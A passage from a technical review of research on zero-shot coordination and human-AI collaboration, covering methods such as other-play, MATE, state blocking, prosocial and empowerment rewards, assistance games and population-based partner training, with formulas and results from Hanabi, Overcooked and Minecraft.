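With a large bonus, Alice and Bob both act partly at random, so neither signal has a reliable meaning and showing the pet becomes more attractive. Forkel and colleagues proved that learning that follows the exact gradient reaches the same policy from any starting point if the weight on entropy is above some finite threshold, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. An earlier version of the theorem also covered learning in separate steps from noisy estimates, which is how agents learn in practice,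 but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

The method still worked very well in Hanabi. With two players, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score only from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The method was standard PPO with one unusual setting, and in two-player Hanabi it beat the best earlier methods designed for play with strangers.

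Training with a partly random partner can remove private codes, but it fails when a good joint solution needs a reliable partner. If showing Bob the pet deducts 8 points instead of 3, the best policy without a code scores 2. But a Bob who acts partly at random will sometimes guess wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead. In the kitchen game, a very large entropy bonus would likewise keep the partner's passing erratic, which can encourage the agent to do the task alone.

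In the Card Alignment Game, Benintendi and colleagues tried entropy weights of up to 100,000, and none raised the cross-play score above chance.

### Agreeing on a target during the game

Two people facing the five cards would probably look at the one they wanted, notice where the other was looking, and settle on a card within a few seconds. Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), gives agents a way of doing this. It adds three things to ordinary training:

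1. Other-play gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game, so that always choosing the green card doesn't work.
2. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as an extra layer of its input image. The program translates the map into the agent's own relabelled view, so that attention to a card appears on that same card.
3. A term in the loss draws each agent's attention towards the objects its partner is about to attend to.

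To calculate the loss, an object detector first marks the relevant objects in the image. The program adds up the attention that agent i gives to each object e at step t, which gives a set of proportions pᵢ(e). It then looks ahead in the recorded game to find when the partner j next attends to each object. An object that the partner attends to δ steps later gets a weight of η^δ, where η is a number below 1. Dividing these weights by their total gives the target qⱼ(e). The loss is

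L_MATE = −(1/2T) Σ qⱼ(e) log pᵢ(e)

where T is the number of steps and the sum runs over both agents, all steps and all objects. The program adds this to the usual PPO loss with a weight λ.

Suppose η is 0.9, and the partner attends to the red card now and the blue card two steps later. The weights are 1 and 0.81, so the target is 55 percent red and 45 percent blue. The agent has to use the partner's map to learn to meet such targets, because the colours change from game to game and it can't just memorise one.

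MATE agents scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play, with standard errors of about 0.01 over 48 training runs. Their attention often started on different cards and gradually converged on one. In cross-play, partners still picked different cards in about 18 percent of games.

The researchers also removed each of the three parts, one at a time. Without other-play, the agents went back to private conventions and scored perfectly in self-play but at chance with strangers. Without either the partner's map or the added loss, they stayed at chance. The version without the loss is the most informative comparison because its agents, like those in the full method, can see each other's attention. Ordinary other-play and high-entropy agents can't see their partners, and without that view, no method that treats the cards as interchangeable could beat chance with a stranger.

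#### Foraging and cooking

MATE's advantage was smaller in games where agents can learn something from each other's movements. In a foraging game, two agents on a grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they must work together to collect each one. Ordinary self-play agents scored 0.356 with their training partners and 0.229 with strangers, while MATE agents scored 0.460 and 0.446. Agents given high-entropy training scored higher than ordinary self-play agents with both kinds of partner, but there was still a gap between their two scores.

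The cooking test used a kitchen from OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked in which each agent sees only part of the room. One agent knows the recipe, and the other has to work it out from what its partner carries and puts in the pot.

| Method | Cross-play score in OvercookedV2 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-play | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| High entropy | 125.3 | 14.4 |
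| MATE | 132.2 | 3.0 |

MATE has the highest average, but its leads over other-play (15.4 points, with a standard error of about 11) and high entropy (6.9 points, with a standard error of about 15) could be due to chance. The comparison favours high entropy somewhat, because the researchers reported the weight that did best in cross-play. MATE's scores varied much less from one pair of strangers to the next, which would matter to someone who has to work with whichever agent they are given.

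In exchange for this reliability, MATE agents scored lower with their training partners, at 143.3 compared with 167.6 for ordinary self-play. They could also make only limited use of each other's attention, because their fields of view overlapped in 262 of 400 steps, and then by about 11 of the 50 cells each could see.

Changing how the agents saw the kitchen made a larger difference than the choice of method. Gessler and colleagues had reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 by centring each agent's image on that agent. With the original images, the agents had formed conventions based on fixed positions in the room, and swapping the ingredients didn't remove those conventions.

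### Strangers who learned differently

In all of these cross-play tests, the stranger came from the same training program with a different random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy. They trained other-play agents in Yokai, another cooperative game, using many versions of the program that differed in details such as network type and learning rate schedule. Agents from the eleven versions that produced competent players averaged 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from another, so the details made no measurable difference. The result covers only one game and agents trained by other-play.

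A person hasn't learned by any of these methods, so Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, proposed testing agents with partners trained by other algorithms. They added a reward for diverse behaviour to self-play and reported leading results on this test in Hanabi. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE this way. A MATE agent's partners had all learned to follow and return its attention, which is a kind of shared convention. An agent trained by another method might use its attention map quite differently.

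Language models may already share some conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested Hanabi teams that combined one copy of Grok 3 Mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. When each model played only with copies of itself, the average scores were 14.9 and 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, without the collapse seen when self-play agents are paired with strangers. One possible reason is that both models learned from human writing and so interpret hints in similar ways. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models.

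### Signals that a person can read

A person who meets an agent for the first time can use only signals that make sense without joint training. An onion on the counter makes sense because it shows what the agent has done and what the partner could do next. But the person would not know that a hint about the fifth colour means "discard your first card". A coordination measure calculated between training partners does not reward an agent for choosing signals that a stranger would understand.

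People should in principle be able to read MATE's signal, since it consists of attention to objects both partners can see. But people don't supply attention maps. A designer would have to estimate one, perhaps from an eye tracker, and also show the person what the agent was attending to. Lee and colleagues hoped to infer human attention in later work. The estimate would need to be fairly accurate, because MATE's performance on the card task fell to chance when its agents lost their partner's map. A cook may also glance at a pot just to check it, without intending to use it next.

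The method also needs an object detector during training, which is easy to provide for cards and kitchens but harder where the relevant objects aren't known in advance. The tests involved no people, and Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether people would find the signal useful.

#### Learning from where a partner goes

Movement is a simpler signal, because people produce it anyway. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can learn to respond to it. In one of the paper's games, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, and each training run settles on its own division. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with strangers, although every agent could see where the others were going.

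State blocking trains a second set of agents to act as partners. The program picks a state s̃ from earlier play and penalises these partners for coming near it:

r′ = r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

Here s′ is the state they reach, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partners still have to do the task, so they learn detours and other ways of dividing the goals. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. It receives no penalty and isn't told which state they are avoiding, so it has to adjust to what they do. It scored 982 in self-play and 957 with strangers.

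In Counter Circuit, state blocking raised the cross-play score from 32 to 168. When Kang and colleagues left out the penalised partners but kept the rest of the method, the score fell to 38. They also tested the agents in one-minute games with 40 people. State blocking scored higher than six other methods in all five kitchens, with fewer collisions per soup and higher ratings for fluency.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding private conventions. Training with varied partners also leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, which Lupu and colleagues identified as the other cause of failure. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with state blocking scored 246 with copies of themselves, while agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 158, so people may have done better with the state-blocking agents partly because those agents were better at cooking.

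## Objectives that aim at the human's benefit

A coordination drive rewards an agent for dependence between partners, which is expected to benefit the person. Some researchers instead reward the agent for benefiting the person. Such an agent should coordinate when that helps the person and work separately when it doesn't.

### A share in the partner's reward

If the agent and its partner have separate rewards, a designer can include a share of the partner's reward in the agent's. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studied this in games where two players each choose to hunt or forage. The table lists player 1's reward first.

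| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts | h, h | g, c |
| Player 1 forages | c, g | m, m |

The game is a generalised stag hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together is best for both players, and hunting alone is the worst result for the hunter. A prosocial agent i with partner j maximises

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

where α is the weight on the partner's reward. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally. It prefers to hunt if it thinks the partner will hunt with a probability above

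p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Suppose h is 2, c and m are 1, and g is −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt more than 75 percent of the time. With α at 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, partly because the agent now counts the 2 points that its partner would lose by hunting alone.

The threshold reaches zero when α equals (m − g)/(c − g). From that value up, the agent hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do. Even a selfish partner then earns more by hunting and learns to do so, which is how one prosocial agent can move a pair to the better equilibrium. An agent that counts both rewards equally has a large enough α only if c + g ≥ 2m, meaning the pair earns at least as much in total when one player hunts alone as when both forage. In the example the pair earns less, so the result depends on what the players expect at the start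 and how they learn.

In simulations of the simple game, one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two did, but results were less consistent in grid games. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the player who picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both players. If one agent waits for plants to mature, its partner easily learns to wait too. But in a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest player, who usually meets it alone while exploring. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag, so making only one player prosocial helped little. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that selfish play is better when the partner doesn't adapt enough.

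#### How people judged prosocial agents

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested prosocial agents with 501 people. In their game, Coins, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Some agents sought only their own reward, while others aimed for an equal balance between the two players' rewards. The researchers also made clumsy versions of both kinds by replacing half of the agents' actions.

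People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer. In the first two studies, ratings of warmth and competence were better predictors of which agents people preferred than the scores people earned. People tended to prefer agents they rated as warmer and, to a slight degree, those they rated as less competent. In the third study, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose between another round with it and a round alone. Each one-unit increase in rated warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.1, while rated competence made no detectable difference.

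Prosocial agents can also make people uncomfortable. Some participants took coins from them because it was easy and said they felt guilty about it.

#### When the reward is already shared

In Overcooked, both cooks receive the same reward R, so

Uᵢ = (1 − α)R + αR = R

for every value of α. Prosocial reward therefore changes nothing, and it can't cure self-sufficient play.

The person may still want something that the shared reward leaves out, such as taking part in the cooking. The agent can pursue that only if a designer measures it or the agent infers it.

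### Keeping the person's options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid inferring the person's goal. They reward the agent for increasing the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions that the person could take from situation s, S is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between A and S. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the sequences. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone trapped in one state has 0.

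The agent's reward is r + λE(s), where r covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. The social influence reward, by contrast, is based on the agent's effect on the person.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid, with a simulated person surrounded by four heavy blocks. The agent could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The table compares this agent with agents that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

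| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. When it failed, the agent had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no new evidence, so neither could make progress.

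The researchers also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game where players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations and used the variance of the craft's final positions instead. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the first copilot and 17 percent with the second.

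The weight on the bonus had to be small. With too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a craft has fewer places it can go once it has landed.

#### Empowerment in the kitchen game

In the kitchen game, the person's choice affects what the team serves only if the agent relies on it. If empowerment is measured only by influence over what the team serves, the person has 1 bit when the agent relies on them and none when it works alone. With a person who passes half the time, relying on them earns 5 points and working alone earns 6. Any weight on empowerment above 1 point per bit therefore makes the agent rely on the person, even if it can't predict their actions at all.

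This is relevant to Barton and colleagues' concern that agents will stop coordinating with people they can't model, because an agent can leave a choice open to someone without predicting what they will choose. But the agent gets the same bonus whether or not the person uses the choice, so if the weight is above 6, it will wait at the counter indefinitely for a person who never passes.

#### Measuring the control a person actually uses

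*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. Its measure, effective empowerment, is

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the agent, aₜ is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later.

An agent with this objective gets no bonus for waiting for a person who never passes or one who always passes, because that person's action never varies. If the agent relies on the person, the bonus is 1 bit when they pass half the time and 0.47 bits when they pass 90 percent of the time. The smaller bonus for dependable people does little harm in the kitchen game, since relying on them already earns more soup. In other tasks, the agent might gain by keeping the person's behaviour varied when they would rather settle on one thing.

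The paper proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

J is the person's average reward over many possible goals, β measures how rationally the person acts, and e is the base of natural logarithms. A high value of E thus guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, that the measure covers a long enough time horizon, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is doubtful in a kitchen, where people want served soup much more than an onion on a particular counter.

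To estimate effective empowerment, the researchers train neural networks to recognise which future states followed a given situation. One score takes the human's action into account and another leaves it out. The difference between them estimates

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

which is positive if the human's action made that future more likely. The agent receives this difference as its reward.

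They tested the method in Overcooked with a human proxy. The table gives the average task reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but the baselines were weak. A random assistant beat both of the other methods in Cramped Room, and the comparison didn't include an agent trained on the soup reward.

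In one Coordination Ring game, the agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although filling another pot that was nearly full would probably have produced soup sooner. The agent had learned to follow its partner's lead without any reward for coordination.

#### What the agent still has to estimate

Both forms of empowerment work without a model of the person's goal, but they require other estimates. The method of Du and colleagues requires knowing which actions the person could take and where those actions would lead. Effective empowerment requires a record of the person's actions and an estimate of the futures that follow them. Those futures depend on what the person does next, so the method must still learn something about the person's behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies observing human actions as a practical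 difficulty and reports no tests with real people.

People also don't always want more options. The same paper gives the example of a family that has fewer holiday options after deciding to have a child. An assistant that maximised their options would discourage that decision. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can also reduce a bystander's control, so that different actions by the bystander all lead to the same result.

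### Measuring how much the person gains

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked thirty experienced players of *Honor of Kings*, a video game between two teams of five, to choose their most important goals. More of them chose a high individual score than chose winning. They also wanted to participate in the action, have more highlights and collect more resources.

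Rewarding an agent directly for these achievements has a drawback, because a good player will achieve some of them alone. The agent can then receive reward for standing nearby. The researchers therefore define the human gain from an action a in situation s as

Δ(s, a) = E[ G | s, a ] − V₀(s)

G is the total reward for the person's goals from that point on, and V₀ is the total the person could expect with the original agents as teammates. If a player could expect three more highlights with those agents and four after some new action, the gain is one. The baseline is a person playing with the original agents, not a person playing without an agent.

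Training has two stages. The first estimates V₀ from games between a model of a human player and the original agents. The second retrains the agents for both the task and human gain, discarding actions that bring no positive gain. Half of this training uses agent-only teams so that the agents can still win.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the reward for the person's goals directly. These agents followed the simulated human around for the whole game and helped it achieve its goals, but they won so rarely that the researchers didn't test them with people.

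The formula alone doesn't explain why the gain-trained agents did better. Subtracting V₀ from the return doesn't change the average policy gradient, because V₀ depends only on the situation. The improvement must therefore come from discarding unhelpful actions, less noisy learning or some other detail of the training.

In the tests with people, one person and four agents played against a fixed team. The table compares the original agents with those trained to benefit the human.

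| | Top 1% of players: original | Top 1%: human gain | Top 30%: original | Top 30%: human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Individual score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

Players achieved more of their own goals and rated the experience higher, although they won slightly less often. The percentages suggest that each win rate comes from about 150 games, in which case the differences could be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so some real decrease is likely.

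The retrained agents sometimes helped by holding back. In one game, the original agent competed with its human teammate for a monster that gives resources, while the retrained agent left the monster to the person. A designer who measured only wins would have missed this benefit.

### Working towards a goal that only the person knows

A survey can tell a designer what players want in general, but not what a particular person wants at a particular moment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this uncertainty part of the game. The human and the robot share the reward

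R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Games of this kind are now called assistance games.

In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip to the human and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot might take that as a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

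The human does better by giving up 0.02 to teach the robot something worth 4.1 points. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Teaching and learning arise because they help the human, without a separate reward for either.

However, the robot has to know how the human is using the signal. The best pair of policies depends on the two agreeing on a plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave how to reach such an agreement to later work. Self-play agents face the same problem with strangers, so optimising the human's reward does not remove the need for coordination.

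#### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of *Minecraft*, but only the person can see the plan. The pair gains 1 point for every correct action on a block and loses 1 for every incorrect action.

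The researchers first trained assistants with PPO and a fixed model of a human builder. The table shows how the same human model did with different assistants on houses that weren't used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
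| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The basic PPO assistant contributed almost nothing, even though its reward was exactly the same as the person's. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned that building loses points. An action raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be correct, and an assistant that doesn't yet understand the person's plan will rarely reach that level. This resembles the drift towards self-sufficient play, except that the assistant leaves the work to the person.

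AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and future rewards, then uses these predictions to search through possible continuations before it acts. In tests with real people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When one person removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

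This success still depends on a good model of the human during training, so an assistance game doesn't avoid the difficulty of modelling people. The best models combined imitation of recorded players with a search for good actions.

#### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues see a similar problem in chatbots. Training usually rewards each response by how highly people rate it on its own, which discourages an assistant from asking what the user wants. A clarifying question may be unhelpful as an answer but improve the later responses. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses this by rewarding language models for their contribution to the whole collaboration.

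In one evaluation of a writing assistant, people rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. The highest scores were for assistance that significantly improved their efficiency and results. Such ratings reflect the person's benefit more closely than a count of how often the person and the assistant respond to each other, but they don't identify which reply helped.

### Whether to reward benefit or coordination

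The case for rewarding benefit is that an assistant can coordinate closely with a person and still leave them worse off. The goal-inferring assistants in Du and colleagues' study chose their moves by watching the person's, but sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. An assistant can also help a lot with little coordination. In *Minecraft*, for example, it can save the person work by digging a foundation, even if it knows very little about the planned house.

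Supporters of coordination drives can reply that benefit is harder to measure at each step, but the better coordination measures have similar problems. A program can record a handover as soon as it happens, whereas the soup comes much later and the person's satisfaction may show only in a questionnaire. Measuring benefit also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. However, the influence reward also compares the agent's action with ones it didn't take, and constructive interdependence depends on whether the onion later ends up in a soup.

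Frequent feedback isn't enough by itself either. The *Minecraft* assistant's reward measured progress towards the person's goal after every action, but the assistant still learned to do almost nothing when trained with PPO. The reward also varied with the person's actions, which made it hard to tell when the assistant had helped.

The two approaches also address different problems. If the person wants only soup, rewarding benefit is the same as rewarding the task, and the agent can still settle for working without the person's help. A coordination term could help it find a better joint policy. If the person also values taking part, task reward is an incomplete measure of benefit, and using their onions may be worth making less soup.

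In the kitchen game, a handover bonus can make an agent with poor forecasts rely on the person even when this yields less soup. The resulting policy is better for the person if they value each handover as much as the bonus rewards it, but worse if they care only about soup and keep passing at the same rate. The right weight for the bonus therefore depends partly on the person's preferences, which a designer could investigate with a survey like the one in *Honor of Kings*.

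## Training with varied or human-like partners instead

The main alternative to a coordination drive is to keep the task reward unchanged and change the agent's training partners. An agent that ignores onions on the counter may never have trained with a partner who left any there. Better partners would provide that experience without the risks of a coordination bonus, since an agent rewarded only for soup gains nothing by blocking the person's way or passing one onion back and forth.

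### Learning from a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of trained agent in Overcooked. One learned by self-play. Another learned by population-based training, in which agents train with each other and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third started with self-play, then a human proxy gradually took over as its partner.

The first two kinds of agent scored far lower with a second, unfamiliar proxy than with their usual partners, and the proxy-trained agent did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, who each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Teams with the proxy-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens, and in the other two they scored about as well as teams with the better of the other agents. Over all five kitchens, the proxy-trained agent's lead over each of the other two kinds was statistically significant.

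The self-play agents behaved rigidly. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The proxy-trained agent used both pots and tended to fit its route to the person's when it carried onions, so its actions had come to depend on its partner's even though it was not rewarded for this.

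The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents. It was also weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the proxies imitated people badly. The method needed a good model of human play in Counter Circuit, because that is the kitchen where an agent can most easily ignore its partner, but its model was poorest there.

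The benefit may have come from the proxy's randomness rather than its human-like behaviour. A proxy acts more randomly than a trained agent, so it leads its partner into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues doubted this explanation because population-based training should also have widened the range but had not helped, though they could not rule it out.

### Building a population of partners

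Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety could work without any human data. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), has two stages. The first produces a set of partners π₁, …, πₙ. The second freezes them and trains the agent π to do well with all of them on average:

maximise (1/n) Σ R(π, πᵢ)

The partners come from 32 separate self-play runs, which may settle on different conventions. The program saves each run's network at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end, so the agent practises with beginners, average players and experts.

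The beginners and average players were essential. With a human proxy, FCP teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with experts. With a partner that had never trained, FCP teams delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. FCP also did better with the human proxy than an agent trained with such a proxy, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues doubted.

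In a study with 114 people, those paired with FCP agents scored significantly higher than those paired with agents trained through self-play, in a population that trained together, or with a human proxy. Participants also preferred FCP to all three. The comparison with the proxy-trained agent may slightly favor FCP, because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded human games per kitchen to divide between the training and test proxies, while Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17.

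#### Partners that differ on purpose

Separate self-play runs can produce similar partners. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore reward the partners for variety. In their method, MEP, each partner receives

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies and α is a weight. The second term is larger for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes. If the partners go to the left pot 80 percent of the time and to the right pot 20 percent, choosing the right pot earns 1.61α and choosing the left earns 0.22α.

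The entropy bonus can produce variety that is of little use. In Counter Circuit, the partners' average policy had an entropy of 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with α at 0.05. A perfectly even choice among the game's six actions has an entropy of 1.792, so the partners, taken together, chose almost evenly among all six, including standing still. Much of this variety probably doesn't resemble how people cook.

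In its second stage, MEP pairs the agent more often with partners it does badly with. It ranks the n partners from 1 (easiest) to n (hardest) and chooses each with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With three partners and β at 1, the hardest gets half of the games. Zhao, Song and colleagues prove that if some partner in the population plays closely enough to how a person plays, the agent's worst score in the population sets a minimum for its score with that person.

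The other two methods that Biswas and colleagues tested, HSP and COLE, vary the population in different ways. HSP gives its partners hidden rewards of their own, to imitate people's habits and biases. COLE keeps adding agents and concentrates their training on partners that are hard to cooperate with.

#### Varying the kitchen as well

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained in 6,000 small generated kitchens with frozen earlier copies of itself. The training program favours combinations of kitchen and partner in which the team scores poorly. In five unfamiliar kitchens, the agent did better with a human proxy than agents trained using three other methods of choosing kitchens, and the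 researchers report an advantage with people too. But a team may score poorly only because the pots are far apart, so the program can spend training time on slow kitchens where coordination is not the difficulty.

### Generating partners and recognising them

A population contains a limited number of partners. GAMMA, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, uses one to create more. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it, on recorded games. An encoder q turns a partner's recorded game τ into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder p uses z to predict what that partner does next. Training maximises

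E[ Σ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ) ] − β D[ q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ]

where aₜ is the partner's action at step t and hₜ is its history up to then. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the lists close to a simple distribution p(z), so that the program can draw new ones from it. Each new list makes the decoder behave like a different partner, including some that fall between members of the original population.

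Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, add a way to recognise a partner during play. Their method, TALENTS, groups the lists into clusters that stand for strategies and trains the agent to respond to each one. In a game with a stranger, it gives every cluster c a weight, and updates the weights after each of the stranger's actions:

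1. Multiply w_c by exp(−ηℓ_c), where ℓ_c is minus the logarithm of the probability that cluster c gave to the action, and η is a learning rate.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Replace each weight with (1 − α)w_c + α/K, where K is the number of clusters.

The agent then plays its response to the cluster with the largest weight. The third step matters when a person changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, "passes onions" and "cooks alone", with η at 1 and α at 0.1. Even after a long spell of solo cooking, "passes onions" keeps a weight of 0.05. If the person then puts down an onion, which has a probability of 0.6 under "passes onions" and 0.1 under "cooks alone", the weight of "passes onions" rises to about 0.27. A second onion brings it to about 0.67, and the agent switches. Without the third step, if twenty earlier actions had each favoured "cooks alone" as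 strongly as an onion favours "passes onions", it would take about twenty onions to outweigh them.

Li, Shi and colleagues tested their agents in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and a time limit on orders. They compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with an ordinary best response to the same population. The table shows average scores with simulated partners that none of the agents had encountered before. Each "preference" partner receives a different mixture of rewards for events in the kitchen.

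| Training population | Agent | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | TALENTS | 596 | 34 |
| FCP | GAMMA | 395 | 38 |
| FCP | Best response | 289 | 56 |
| Preference | TALENTS | 648 | 57 |
| Preference | GAMMA | 388 | 48 |
| Preference | Best response | 640 | 79 |

In Ring, changing the training population helped the ordinary best response about as much as adopting TALENTS did. The test partners were preference partners, which gave an advantage to agents trained with preference partners. In Forced Coordination, the ordinary best response had the highest average with either population. The researchers suggest that generated partners are often ineffective, so an agent that needs their help to serve soup gets too little reward to learn from.

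They also recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Participants rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the ordinary best response, but the researchers reported no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. They removed inactive players and careless survey answers, which, judging by their statistics, left about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings.

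#### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to kitchens where each agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Its method, PIP, trains the partner generator using a second network that receives both players' observations. The agent also learns to predict where its partner is and what the partner will do next.

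The predictions have their own loss, separate from the task reward. This loss falls as the predictions improve, even while they are still too poor to use, so training on it could get the agent past the 0.6 threshold in the kitchen game.

In one layout, with partners the agents had not encountered before, GAMMA scored 163. Adding only the better generator raised this to 182, adding only the predictions raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249. Yang and colleagues also cut off the predictions in a trained agent. Its score fell most with partners who spent the most time out of view, when predictions should be most useful. In the layout that required both players, however, PIP scored 25.4 and the best other method scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

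In the human test, 66 participants each played with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, another method based on generated partners. People scored highest with PIP and most often ranked it first for ease of cooperation. All three agents had trained with generated partners, so the study can't show how PIP would compare with an agent with a coordination drive.

### Giving partners human limits

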